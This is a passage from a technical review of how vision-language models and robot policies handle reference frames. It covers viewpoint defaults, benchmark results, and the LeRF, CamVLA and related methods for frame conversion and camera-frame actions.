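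The method also changed how GPT-4o read ambiguous sentences. Without examples, GPT-4o showed the same pattern as Qwen2-72B, though less extreme. With the new prompt, it took the intrinsic reading 74% of the time for camera questions about cow-like objects and 83% of the time for questions from the object's perspective. Copying cannot produce both results, so the intrinsic reading was a real default, opposite to the same model family's default with pictures in COMFORT. A developer cannot safely assume that a default found with one prompt will hold for another prompt, let alone for images.

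### Scores of general models in 2026

*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training models to draw reference frames, tested newer general models on picture questions selected from three benchmarks. The OmniSpatial questions use the viewpoint of the camera, of somebody or something in the picture, or of an imagined observer. The 3DSRBench questions are about which way objects face and how several objects relate to each other. The ViewSpatial-Bench questions are about facing directions and where objects lie, both from a person's viewpoint. All the models in this table reasoned before answering, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

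| Model | OmniSpatial: camera | OmniSpatial: in the picture | OmniSpatial: imagined | 3DSRBench: orientation | 3DSRBench: several objects | ViewSpatial: facing | ViewSpatial: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81.4 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 45.1 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83.3 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 47.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 51.5 | 60.1 |
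| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 80.4 | 42.6 | 49.4 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.7 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 51.0 | 57.4 |

Every model scored 26 to 38 points lower on OmniSpatial when the viewpoint moved from the camera to something in the picture. These questions state or imply the viewpoint, so the gap reflects difficulty switching viewpoints and does not show which one models assume by default. More reasoning did not reliably close the gap. When Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning effort was raised from medium to high, it gained about 6 points on viewpoints in the picture and lost about 4 on imagined ones.

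These scores also don't measure a single ability. GPT-5.6-Terra was the best of the six models at locating objects from a person's viewpoint but the worst at judging facing directions on the same benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, scored 11 points higher than it did on facing directions.

Xiao and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models falling back on the camera's viewpoint. One of their examples asks which side a person in red shorts is on from the viewpoint of a person in red gloves. Qwen3.5-9B answered "left", which is correct from the camera's viewpoint but wrong from that of the person in gloves. But they chose the examples to illustrate the problem, and an accuracy score does not show which wrong answer a model gave. A model can be marked wrong because it used the camera's viewpoint or because it misjudged which way someone was facing.

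The table also omits stronger models. It includes Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, but not the flagship, Sol, or the newer GPT-6. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models on a task closer to a real command.

### From named viewpoints to open commands

When a test question states the viewpoint, the model doesn't have to choose one, as a robot would if a user said only "put it on the left". The model's score is therefore a fair guide to how it would handle "from where I'm sitting, put it on the left", but not the shorter instruction. Multiple-choice questions rarely include "whose left do you mean?" as an answer, so a model gets no credit for noticing that the words are ambiguous. Choosing the word "left" is also easier than choosing a point on the table, which requires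 a unit and a zero point as well.

Guo and colleagues rendered scenes in which a director faces the model across a table of numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest block from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to give the number of the block it will move. The prompt explains when the director can see a block but does not say that the director's words refer only to blocks the director can see. Six GPT models answered both with and without a preliminary question about which blocks the director can see. Without that question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies, so these five mostly did not default to their own view here.

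Small changes to the prompt shifted the models' default. When the researchers first asked which blocks the director could see, the six models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, even though they mostly listed the visible blocks correctly. Asking which number the director *wants* moved lowered that rate by 12 to 76 points. Guo and colleagues think the preliminary question makes the model treat the director's view as dealt with and read the next question as being about its own view. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, asking first raised correct moves from 12% to 59%, so the question does not always do harm. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, was tested only with the preliminary question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

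These results concern what a speaker can see. Prunty and colleagues point out that working out whether something blocks a line of sight is easier than working out another person's left and right. A model could therefore pass Guo's test and still put the cup on the wrong side. The method carries over to tests of defaults, which have to use the wording that users will use, because a small change in the question can change the viewpoint in the answer, as it did with Tversky and Hard's students.

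In *AlloEgo-VLM*, a paper on training models to give both viewpoints, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, open-ended questions about left and right in pictures. The questions didn't name a viewpoint, and between 95% and 100% of the answers didn't either. A reply such as "the plant is left of the sofa" may be correct from the model's viewpoint but still send the listener to the wrong side.

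Chen and colleagues also used the model Qwen2.5-VL to recognise the target in a simulated robot's search, with commands such as "find the plant right of the sofa". When the sofa faced the robot, the robot reached the expected target in 0 of 10 trials. It succeeded in all 10 with a wheelchair that faced away, so that the wheelchair's left and right matched the robot's. When the command added "from your perspective", the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the sofa and 8 of 10 with the wheelchair. These results are consistent with the model using the camera's frame by default.

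However, the score of 0 out of 10 depends on the answer key. When a command named no viewpoint, the researchers counted only the sofa's own right as correct, although English speakers often mean the viewer's right. If they had counted the robot's right instead, the same model would probably have scored about 9 out of 10, as it did when the command explicitly asked for the robot's right.

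## Training models to work out another viewpoint

A model can choose the wrong side even when the instruction names the frame, as in "from the sofa's point of view, put it on the right." *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the step that fails. The researchers trained probes, small decoders that read a model's internal activations, to recover how two objects in a picture were arranged. When they rotated the decoded layout to the requested viewpoint themselves, it gave the right relation for 95% of the questions. When they decoded the relation directly in the requested frame, it was right for only 33% at the first mention of the objects and 47% at the last. The models had the layout but mostly did not rotate it to the requested viewpoint, and further training on spatial questions had not fixed this.

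Three methods from 2026 add the missing change of viewpoint in different ways. LeRF draws the axes of the other viewpoint's reference frame on the picture, Allocentric Perceiver uses ordinary code to compute coordinates in that frame, and AlloEgo-VLM is trained to state each relation in two frames.

### LeRF: drawing the axes on the picture

Xiao and colleagues built LeRF on Qwen3.5, in a 4B and a 9B version. It answers a question in four steps.

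1. The model outputs either a code word meaning that no new frame is needed or a call to a drawing tool.
2. The call names the reference object or person and gives four points in the picture: the origin and the tips of the front, left and up axes. Each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 1000, counted from the top-left corner.
3. A short program draws the axes as red, green and blue arrows.
4. The model gets the picture back with the arrows on it and answers. The software has deleted the numbers by then, so the model has to read the drawing.

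If a person faces the camera, the arrow marking their left points right in the picture. The model only has to follow this arrow to find what is on the person's left. The front arrow points straight at the camera and has almost no length in the picture, so the program replaces it with a circled dot (a circled cross would mean "away from the camera"). The program chooses the symbol based on the directions of the other two arrows.

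The supervised stage teaches the model to place the four points. Xiao and colleagues took objects and people from three datasets that record each one's position t and rotation R relative to the camera, and computed the correct points:

o = π(t)

p_d = o + s J R e_d

Here π projects a point in space onto the picture, and e_d is a unit vector along the front, left or up axis. R rotates that vector into the camera's frame, as in the table-top example. J converts a small movement in space into a movement in the picture, and s sets the length of the arrows. About a fifth of the examples need no new frame, which teaches the model when to skip the drawing.

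In the reinforcement stage, the model makes eight attempts at each question drawn from a pool of about 8,000. An attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score does not depend on the axes, so a correct answer scores the same whether they are drawn well or badly. To protect what the model learned in the first stage, this training adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, not the prediction of the four points.

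The results below are for the 9B model on OmniSpatial, in percentages of correct answers.

| Training | Camera's viewpoint | Viewpoint in the picture | Imagined viewpoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| supervised only | 69.8 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 40.9 |
| reinforcement only, no drawing | 80.3 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 54.3 |
| both, no drawing | 72.9 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
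| both, with drawing (LeRF) | 74.3 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 58.0 |

LeRF gained 7 points on viewpoints in the picture and 11 on imagined ones. It gained between 1.6 and 8.7 points on the other two benchmarks. The largest of those gains was in locating objects from a person's viewpoint, where accuracy rose from 65.5% to 74.2%.

LeRF also lost 6 points on questions about the camera's own view. It drew a frame for only 3% of those questions, so unnecessary drawings can't explain the loss. The model's score on them fell 10 points in the supervised stage, and the reinforcement stage recovered less than half of that. This training could make a robot perform worse if most of its instructions are given from its own camera's viewpoint.

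### How much the drawing matters

Most of the gain remains without the drawn arrows. With both training stages but no arrows, the model scored 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for the full method. The arrows made no useful difference for viewpoints in the picture. They raised the score by 6 points for imagined observers, perhaps because there is nobody in the picture to look at. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 83 such questions, so the gain would be about five questions.

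Xiao and colleagues also rotated the drawn frame by 90 degrees before returning the picture to the model. Overall accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.1%, and accuracy for imagined viewpoints fell by 8 points, which shows that the model uses the arrows. But accuracy would presumably have fallen far more if the model relied on them completely, and even with the wrong frame, LeRF scored slightly above the untrained model. The model is prompted to follow the drawn frame over its own impression of which way something faces, and evidently it often didn't. Someone who inspects the arrows therefore can't be sure that the answer came from them.

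The arrows are fairly accurate. In pictures of people, LeRF-9B placed all three within 30 degrees of the correct direction 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained model and 45% for the specialised orientation model in *Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In pictures of objects, the specialised model did better, at 83% to LeRF-9B's 73%. An error of 30 degrees on the table top would put the end of a 10 cm move about 5 cm off. LeRF also gives no depth or scale, so a robot would still have to convert an arrow in a picture into a direction in its base frame. LeRF-9B took 52 seconds per question on a workstation graphics card, which is faster than the untrained model's 77 seconds but slow for a person waiting for the robot to act.

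### Allocentric Perceiver: computing the frame in code

In *Allocentric Perceiver*, a different team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLM untrained and does the geometry outside it. They had noticed that hiding the picture from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by 15 points on questions from the camera's viewpoint but slightly improved its answers from other viewpoints. They suspect the cause is captions in the training data that call a bag "left of the man" in one place and "right of the man" in another without giving the frame.

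First, the VLM lists the objects that matter to the question, and a detector looks for each one. If the detector finds too few matches for a description such as "light-colored wooden picnic table", the pipeline simplifies the description step by step, then uses the full version to choose among the candidates. A depth model converts each object's pixels into points in space, and the pipeline uses the centre of those points as the object's position.

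The second stage builds the frame. Its origin is the reference object's centre. For a person, a head-pose estimator supplies the forward direction. For anything else, the VLM answers several prompts about which of eight ways the object faces, and the majority wins. If the question describes someone standing at a table and facing a door, the forward direction is simply the line from the table to the door. The code takes "down" from the camera, calculates right = down × front, and converts every position:

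P' = Rᵀ(P − O)

O is the origin, and the columns of R are the right, down and front directions. Suppose a man stands 3 m in front of the camera, facing it, with a bag half a metre to his side, on the left of the picture. In the camera's coordinates (right, down, forward), the man is at (0, 0, 3) and the bag is at (−0.5, 0, 3). The man's front is (0, 0, −1) and down is (0, 1, 0), so his right is (−1, 0, 0). In his frame, the bag is at (+0.5, 0, 0), half a metre to his right.

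In the third stage, the VLM gets the converted coordinates as text, without the picture, and only has to check whether a number is positive or negative. Including the picture changed average accuracy by about 1.5 points.

| Model | Other viewpoints: alone | Other viewpoints: with pipeline | Camera's viewpoint: alone | Camera's viewpoint: with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.9 | 41.3 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
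| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.9 | 46.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 39.6 | 50.3 | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.3 | 60.6 |

Guessing would score about 34% on the other viewpoints. On questions about an object's left side that had two possible answers, guessing would score 50%. All four models scored below that, as one would expect if they were using the camera's left instead of the object's. The pipeline raised their scores to between 51% and 67%.

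Unlike LeRF, the pipeline improved average accuracy from the camera's viewpoint too. But even with exact conversion, about half of the answers from other viewpoints were wrong. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the detections, depths and facing directions used in the arithmetic. One weak point for robots is that the pipeline takes "down" from the camera. This is accurate when the camera is level, but many robots look down at a table from above, so the camera's "down" points partly across the table.

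These models are also old, and the gains may not carry over to newer ones. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) describes a similar, earlier pipeline. When Xiao and colleagues attached it to Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on viewpoints in the picture fell from 47% to 28%, and each question took about six minutes. *DeSpatial* (2026), which lets a VLM request changes of frame from a shared 3D scene, did much better, with 68% on ViewSpatial-Bench, so the poor result may be specific to the earlier pipeline.

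### AlloEgo-VLM: answering in both frames

LeRF and Allocentric Perceiver each use only one frame. Chen and colleagues trained AlloEgo-VLM to give two answers to a question such as "Where is the plant?", one as seen in the picture and one from the reference object's viewpoint.

The AlloEgo-View dataset has about 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Each contains a picture, an open question, and an answer in a fixed format that describes the scene, states which way each object faces, and gives the spatial relation from both the camera's and the object's viewpoints. GPT-4o drafted the answers. Software then corrected the positions in the picture and added which object was closer, while people corrected the facing directions and the relations from the object's viewpoint. In one example, a man in a boxing stance faces the camera, with a woman behind him towards the right of the picture.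 GPT-4o placed her on the man's right, and the corrected answer placed her behind him to his left.

Once the researchers had about 500 examples made this way, they trained an add-on for the VLM, used it to draft more examples, had people check them, and trained again. They repeated this for five rounds. A small classifier turns on the add-on for questions about direction. It made no mistakes in its test, but the test was easy because the questions not about direction covered subjects such as maths and finance. The classifier doesn't judge whether a direction is ambiguous.

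Chen and colleagues defined two measures. The view ambiguity rate is the share of answers that name no viewpoint when the question doesn't either. View-specific accuracy is the share of correct answers among those that do name one. They report both only for models without their training. Those models almost never named a viewpoint, so their view-specific accuracy is based on very few answers. The percentages fit a test of 405 questions. If the test had that many, Gemma 3's accuracy of 100% comes from one answer, GPT-4o's 67% from three and Qwen2.5-VL's 50% from 22. The ambiguity rate would be little use for assessing the trained model, because its format requires it to name a viewpoint.

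GPT-4o scored how closely the trained model's answers matched the human-checked ones, from 1 to 10. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 4.5 to 8.2 for the camera's viewpoint and from 2.7 to 6.3 for the object's. GPT-4o's own answers, given detailed instructions, scored 7.3 and 5.9. The object's viewpoint remained harder after training. These similarity scores don't measure how often a model confused left with right, an error that would send a robot the wrong way.

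The simulated search is more informative. A robot drove to the reference object, and a detector drew a red box around each candidate target. The VLM described where each boxed object was, and the software picked the description that best matched the command. A trial succeeded if the robot chose the expected target and came within 1.5 m of it. The table gives successes out of 10.

| Reference object | No viewpoint stated: untrained | No viewpoint stated: trained | "From your perspective": untrained | "From your perspective": trained |
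|---|---|---|---|---|
| table with no front | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| sofa facing the robot | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| chair facing the robot | 2 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| chair facing sideways | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| human figure facing the robot | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| wheelchair facing away | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| total out of 60 | 34 | 47 | 42 | 49 |

When the command stated no viewpoint, the whole gain came from the scenes with the sofa and the chair that faced the robot. Total successes in the other four scenes fell from 32 to 27. The trained model failed half the time in the wheelchair scene, even though either frame gave the same answer there. Chen and colleagues attribute this to viewing angles that hid which way the wheelchair was facing. For commands that said "from your perspective", detailed instructions without any training also reached 49 out of 60.

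### What each method needs

| Method | Needed for training | Needed when it runs | Object with no front |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeRF | recorded positions and rotations; questions with known answers | a drawing program | left out of the supervised training |
| Allocentric Perceiver | nothing | a detector, a depth model and a head-pose estimator | gets a front anyway |
| AlloEgo-VLM | about 4,000 answers checked by people | the add-on and the classifier | gets only the camera's description |

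Training labels also determine which viewpoints a model learns. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) trained an older VLM on the positions of people's shoulders and hips. The model then did well from people's viewpoints, but gained only about 14 points on a benchmark with many animals and other non-human viewpoints. Training on the directions objects faced gained 21 points on the same benchmark. In *SpatialASM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid orientation labels at the reasoning stage by having an image generator render the scene from other viewpoints during training. Their average gains were smaller, at 1.2 to 3.5 points.

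These methods depend on someone first deciding what counts as an object's front. LeRF's training objects include mugs and teapots, whose fronts the researchers assigned by hand. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts requires exactly one of eight facing directions for every object, so even a plain ball, which has no front, is assigned one, and the code calculates its left and right from that. For people, the same prompt tells the model to use the direction of the head and ignore the body. If someone standing side-on to the robot turns their head to look at it and says "on my left", the code calculates their left from the direction of their head.

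*Orient Anything V2* introduces a model that predicts whether an object has zero, one, two or four possible fronts. If the object has no front, "left" can't be defined from the object's own frame, and if it has two, "left" could mean either of two opposite sides. On one test, the model chose the correct direction out of eight 86% of the time. On four of five other image sets, its estimate was within 30 degrees of the labelled direction in only 43% to 65% of cases.

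### A named viewpoint and an intended one

All three methods help convert a scene into another frame, but none of them works out which frame a speaker meant. In LeRF's supervised training, the questions that call for another frame either name the person or object whose viewpoint applies or ask which way it faces. Allocentric Perceiver's prompt includes a rule to use the camera's perspective when the question specifies none. That default is sensible for answering questions about pictures. But if a person across the table from a robot says "move the cup 10 to the left", and the camera looks out from the robot's side, the rule selects the robot's left and the pipeline skips the conversion it was built to do.

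In the simulated search, AlloEgo-VLM defaulted instead to the sofa's frame. The trained robot went to the sofa's own right in all 10 trials, so it would have failed every time if the speaker had meant the robot's right. If, for example, 60% of speakers mean the sofa's right and 40% mean the robot's, a robot that always uses the sofa's frame can satisfy at most 60% of them, however well it is trained to convert between frames.

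Answering in both reference frames is useful in conversation. "The plant is on the sofa's right, which is the left from here" lets a listener find the plant whichever frame they had in mind. A robot arm, however, can put a cup in only one place. If the robot and the speaker face each other and the robot averages 10 cm to the speaker's left with 10 cm to its own left, the cup stays where it is.

A model can score higher on a test without working out which viewpoint an instruction uses. The *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* describes a model that marked free space "to the right of the chair". Software determined which way the chair faced, used a lookup table to rewrite the request from the camera's viewpoint, and merged the resulting points with those for the original request. This raised the success rate by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points. The merged points can cover both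 sides of the chair, but a robot placing one box still has to choose a side.

A robot also cannot learn a person's frame once and keep using it. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) reports that people who told a system how to move objects switched freely between reference points within one task, often without signalling the change. The researchers judged about 10% of the operations that used such references to be ambiguous. To learn which frame people intend, a model would need examples in which a speaker says "left" without stating a frame, each paired with the place the speaker meant. AlloEgo-View has no such examples, because its questions come from 17 templates and not from people trying to get something moved.

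## The frame in which a robot's actions are expressed

After a model correctly works out that the cup should go to the speaker's left, it still has to express the arm's motion as numbers in some frame. When a language model calls a robot's interface, a prompt or a manual usually lists the axes. A VLA has no such document, because it turns pictures and an instruction directly into motion. It typically outputs seven numbers, with three for the gripper's shift in position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. The axes, origin and scale of these numbers come from the training data, where they are rarely documented.

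### Axes and scales that come from the data

Much of the public training data comes from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pooled demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. For model training, the paper converted each robot's actions to the same seven-number format but did not align the frames. The numbers could represent absolute positions, changes of position or velocities, depending on how each laboratory had controlled its robot. Identical values could therefore produce different motions on two robots, and a model had to infer from the image which robot it was controlling.

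*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), an open model trained on much of this collection, shows how the scale is stored. For each dataset and each of the motion numbers, the developers found the 1st and 99th percentiles, q₁ and q₉₉, and rescaled that range to run from −1 to 1. When the model outputs a value u, software converts it back:

a = q₁ + (u + 1)(q₉₉ − q₁)/2

Suppose one robot's forward steps ranged from −2 to +2 cm. An output of 0.5 then means 1 cm forward, and an output of 0 means no motion. If an operator loads the statistics of another robot, whose steps ranged from −1 to +5 cm, the same 0.5 becomes 3.5 cm. The 0 becomes 2 cm, so the gripper moves forward when it should stay still. The software reports no error, because both sets of statistics are valid.

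A model can fail even when the correct statistics are loaded. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the general version of a VLA called MolmoAct2 the correct statistics for simulated tasks it had not been specifically trained on, and it completed none of them.

### When the camera moves

Most VLAs predict motion in the robot's base frame, but they receive images in the camera's frame. The model therefore has to learn the transform between the two while learning the task. If the camera never moves during training, the model can learn that things on the left of the image are at positive y, but that mapping fails if the camera is later moved.

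If the camera moves 20 degrees around the robot and the model doesn't account for the change, each motion points 20 degrees off. A 30 cm reach then ends about 10 cm (2 × 30 × sin 10°) from its target, far enough to miss a cup.

That figure assumes that the robot makes the whole reach without looking again. If it looked again after every tiny step and re-aimed with the same 20-degree error, it would follow a curve and reach the target after about 32 cm instead of 30. Real policies carry out several steps from each picture, so the effect of a frame error falls somewhere between these two cases and depends partly on how often the robot looks.

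Moving the camera can severely reduce a robot's success rate. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0, a widely used VLA, on simulated tasks filmed from one viewpoint. It succeeded about 65% of the time from that viewpoint, but 6.3% of the time when the camera was turned 15 degrees.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of test systematic. It varies seven things in the simulated table-top tasks of an earlier benchmark, LIBERO: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. In the first results, models that had scored about 95% on the original tasks could fall below 30% under modest changes. Varying the camera and the starting pose lowered scores the most.

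In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare their model, MCF-Proto, with eight others on this benchmark. The table gives success rates for five of the nine models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Camera | Lighting | Starting pose | Wording | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 4 | 59 | 50 | 72 | 80 | 25 | 34 |
| π0 | 16 | 80 | 7 | 61 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
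| OpenVLA-OFT | 60 | 86 | 37 | 82 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
| π0-FAST | 66 | 73 | 25 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| MCF-Proto | 70 | 98 | 66 | 80 | 93 | 84 | 82 |

All five did worse under changed cameras than under changed lighting, by anything from 7 points (π0-FAST) to 64 (π0).

Unlike new lighting, moving a camera changes the camera-to-base transform. It also changes which objects hide each other and what shape they have in the picture, so the gap between camera and lighting may not come from frame confusion alone. A model could fail because it no longer recognises a drawer handle, even if it has the camera's exact position.

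The score gaps show that VLAs are fragile when the geometry changes, but not how much of that fragility is due to frames. A new starting pose also leaves the transform unchanged, yet four of the five models in the table did worse with new poses than with new cameras. π0 and π0-FAST both learn LIBERO's fixed-frame actions and differ mainly in how they encode them, but their camera scores are 50 points apart. Many policies also have a second camera on the wrist, which is unaffected when somebody moves the one in the room.

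### Predicting motion in the camera's frame

One remedy is to have the model predict actions in the camera's frame. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, did this with a method called OC-VLA. Before training, they converted each demonstrated motion from the robot's base frame into the frame of the camera that filmed it. When the robot runs, software converts the model's predictions back to the base frame. A motion towards the right edge of the image then has the same sign wherever the camera is placed. Their pretraining dataset, DROID, has 1,417 camera viewpoints, and a model predicting in the base frame would have to infer a different transform for each.

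On a real arm, with 15 tasks and 10 trials of each, success rose from 58% with base-frame actions to 68% with camera-frame actions when the camera was where it had been in training. With a new camera near the old one, success rose from 41.3% to 54%. Most of the advantage did not depend on moving the camera, since it was 10 points with the original camera and about 13 with the new one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because, when several cameras film one motion, a base-frame model has to learn to give the same numbers for pictures that look quite different. Camera-frame numbers match what is visible in each picture, so the model may learn more from the same demonstrations. In simulation, with training data filmed by random cameras, switching to the camera frame raised the success rate from 45.2% to 53.2% for a model with continuous outputs and from 38.6% to 52.4% for one that chose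 among fixed steps.

OC-VLA needs calibration, because the software has to know where the camera is to convert the prediction back. CamVLA, the method in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, removes that requirement by having the model estimate the camera's pose from the same picture. The estimate does not have to be complete. The camera's position drops out of a displacement, just as the shift did for the cup. If the gripper moves from c₁ to c₂ in the camera's frame, its motion in the base frame is

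p₂ − p₁ = R (c₂ − c₁)

where R is the camera's rotation. The position drops out for turns too. If a vector describes a turn, with its direction as the axis and its length as the angle, R converts it in the same way. An incremental action in the camera's frame therefore needs only the camera's rotation. An absolute action ("put the gripper at this point") needs the position too, and an error there moves the target by the same amount.

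The result also depends on treating shifts and turns separately. OC-VLA's equations combine them by multiplying whole pose matrices, so the camera's position cancels out only if the gripper does not turn during the step. If the gripper turns by 5 degrees and the camera's position is wrong by 27 cm, the gripper can end up more than 2 cm off.

The CamVLA experiments include an error of that size. The researchers trained on demonstrations from five camera positions, then turned three of the cameras around the robot by up to 15 degrees without telling the model. Each success rate below, in percent, is based on 300 trials across five household tasks. GR00T is a VLA from Nvidia.

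| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T with CamVLA | Error in position | Error in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 | 64.7 | 80.7 | 1.4 cm | 2.5° |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 72.3 | 2.1 cm | 4.7° |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 53.0 | 7.9 cm | 6.0° |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 33.0 | 27.2 cm | 9.4° |

At 15 degrees, the model's camera position was off by 27 cm, which had no effect on the motion. Its rotation error of 9.4 degrees would put a single 30 cm reach about 5 cm off.

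As with OC-VLA, using the camera frame helped even when the camera had not moved. CamVLA added 16 points to π0 at 0 degrees and 13 at 15 degrees. Both versions lost nearly 50 points over that range, so the camera frame improved performance without much reducing the loss from moving the camera. Li and colleagues stopped at 15 degrees because both their model and the baseline did poorly beyond it. CamVLA uses only one camera, placed in the room. The researchers left out wrist cameras so that the model could not rely on a view unaffected by moving the room camera.

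### Drawing the base axes

*AxisGuide* (Jang, Sung and colleagues, 2026) leaves the actions in the base frame and shows the policy where that frame's axes point in the camera picture. The software calculates where the gripper would appear after a small move along x, y or z, and draws the three directions as red, green and blue arrows from the gripper. The arrows are in a separate image, which the policy receives along with the camera picture. They show what the policy's own output means, unlike LeRF's arrows in the previous section, which mark another viewpoint for a model that answers questions.

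In the main test, policies learned to pick up an object from some places on a table and then had to pick it up from new ones. In simulation, the arrows raised success there from 52.4% to 65.7% over 210 trials. On a real arm, with a different policy, success rose from 30% to 50% over 84 trials. The camera, lighting and object stayed the same, so an unfamiliar viewpoint cannot explain the baseline's failures. In that respect, this is cleaner evidence about frames than the camera column of *LIBERO-Plus*.

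The gain also depends on what is drawn on the picture and where. Two earlier methods, which draw the gripper's past path or a line from the gripper towards the scene, scored 51.9% and 52.4% in the same simulation, no better than the policy with no drawing. On a bowl-moving task, arrows at the gripper raised success from 75% to 88%, but the same arrows in the middle of the picture raised it only to 80%.

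AxisGuide needs calibrated cameras to compute the arrows, but the calibration doesn't have to be very accurate. When the assumed camera pose was wrong by 6 degrees and 3 cm, success was still 63.3%. Evidently the policy uses the arrows as a rough guide to direction. Jang and colleagues also saw robots reach an object in a new place and then fail to grasp it. Better axes would not fix that error.

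### Learning a frame for each motion

At each step, MCF-Proto uses the picture and instruction to predict a rotation, which defines a temporary set of axes. It builds the motion in those axes from a small set of shared patterns, then rotates the result back into the fixed frame. Pulling open two drawers that face different ways should then become the same motion in two temporary frames. The method needs no calibration and no labels for its frame. Training only compares the final motion with the demonstration.

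MCF-Proto had the best camera score of the nine models in Yang and colleagues' comparison and led by more on starting poses. How much of this the frame contributed is unclear. The researchers took the method apart on the original LIBERO tasks, where the average success rates were:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| ordinary output in the fixed frame | 93.8% |
| learned frame only | 94.7% |
| shared patterns only | 94.4% |
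| learned frame and shared patterns | 96.9% |
| full method, with two extra training terms | 97.7% |

The learned frame alone added 0.9 points, about as much as results varied between runs. The paper's main results don't show the frame's separate effect on *LIBERO-Plus*, where the large gains are.

The researchers also measured the angle between the demonstrated motion and the nearest of the three learned axes. It was 11 to 19 degrees in the full method. With the learned frame alone it was 33 to 36 degrees, which is no better than chance, though Yang and colleagues present it as the less accurate starting point. In a randomly turned frame, the nearest axis would be about 32 degrees from the motion on average. The frame lined up with the motion only when the model also used the shared patterns. "Learned frame" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what helped, and a person could not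 rely on the axes to find out how the model interprets "left".

### A better frame or more cameras

An alternative is to film the training data from more places. The CamVLA simulations allow a direct comparison, because the researchers trained the same policy, π0, with cameras spaced 15, 30 or 45 degrees apart around a half-circle, then tested it from viewpoints in between. The last column shows the results when the software was given the true camera pose.

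| Training viewpoints | Base frame | Camera frame, estimated pose | Camera frame, true pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 33.2% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| 7 | 25.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% |

Seven viewpoints with camera-frame actions did about as well as thirteen with base-frame actions. For a laboratory that has to collect demonstrations on a real robot, changing the frame takes much less work than adding viewpoints.

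Using the camera frame does not replace varied training data, though. It added 4 points with five viewpoints and 18 with thirteen, so it helped most where the training was already varied. The last column is the best evidence here on how moving a camera affects a policy. With the true pose, the conversion between frames is exact, so it cannot explain why success still halved as the training viewpoints became sparser. The most likely cause is that the images were unlike those in training. For a robot whose camera might get knocked, it makes sense to use the camera frame and also train from varied viewpoints. A laboratory with only one camera position should not expect a change of frame to make up for the missing viewpoints.

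None of these methods changes how a policy interprets the speaker's words. A policy that predicts in the camera's frame may be more likely to treat "left" as the left of the image, but none of the experiments tested that. The instructions in the experiments mostly name an object and a place to put it.

### Telling a general model the frame

General VLMs have usually had no training on robot actions, so they have no learned axes to apply wrongly. A developer has to state the frame in the prompt instead. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most explicit examples, a method called EASG.

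Actions are expressed in the gripper's own frame. The x axis runs across the gap between the two fingers, the z axis points forward along them, and the y axis is perpendicular to both. The software draws these axes on the wrist camera's image. A depth sensor measures the distance along z to the nearest surface, and the blue z arrow ends there. The prompt also gives this distance as a number. The model answers with one line of text containing a direction, a distance in centimetres, an axis of rotation, an angle in degrees and a gripper opening.

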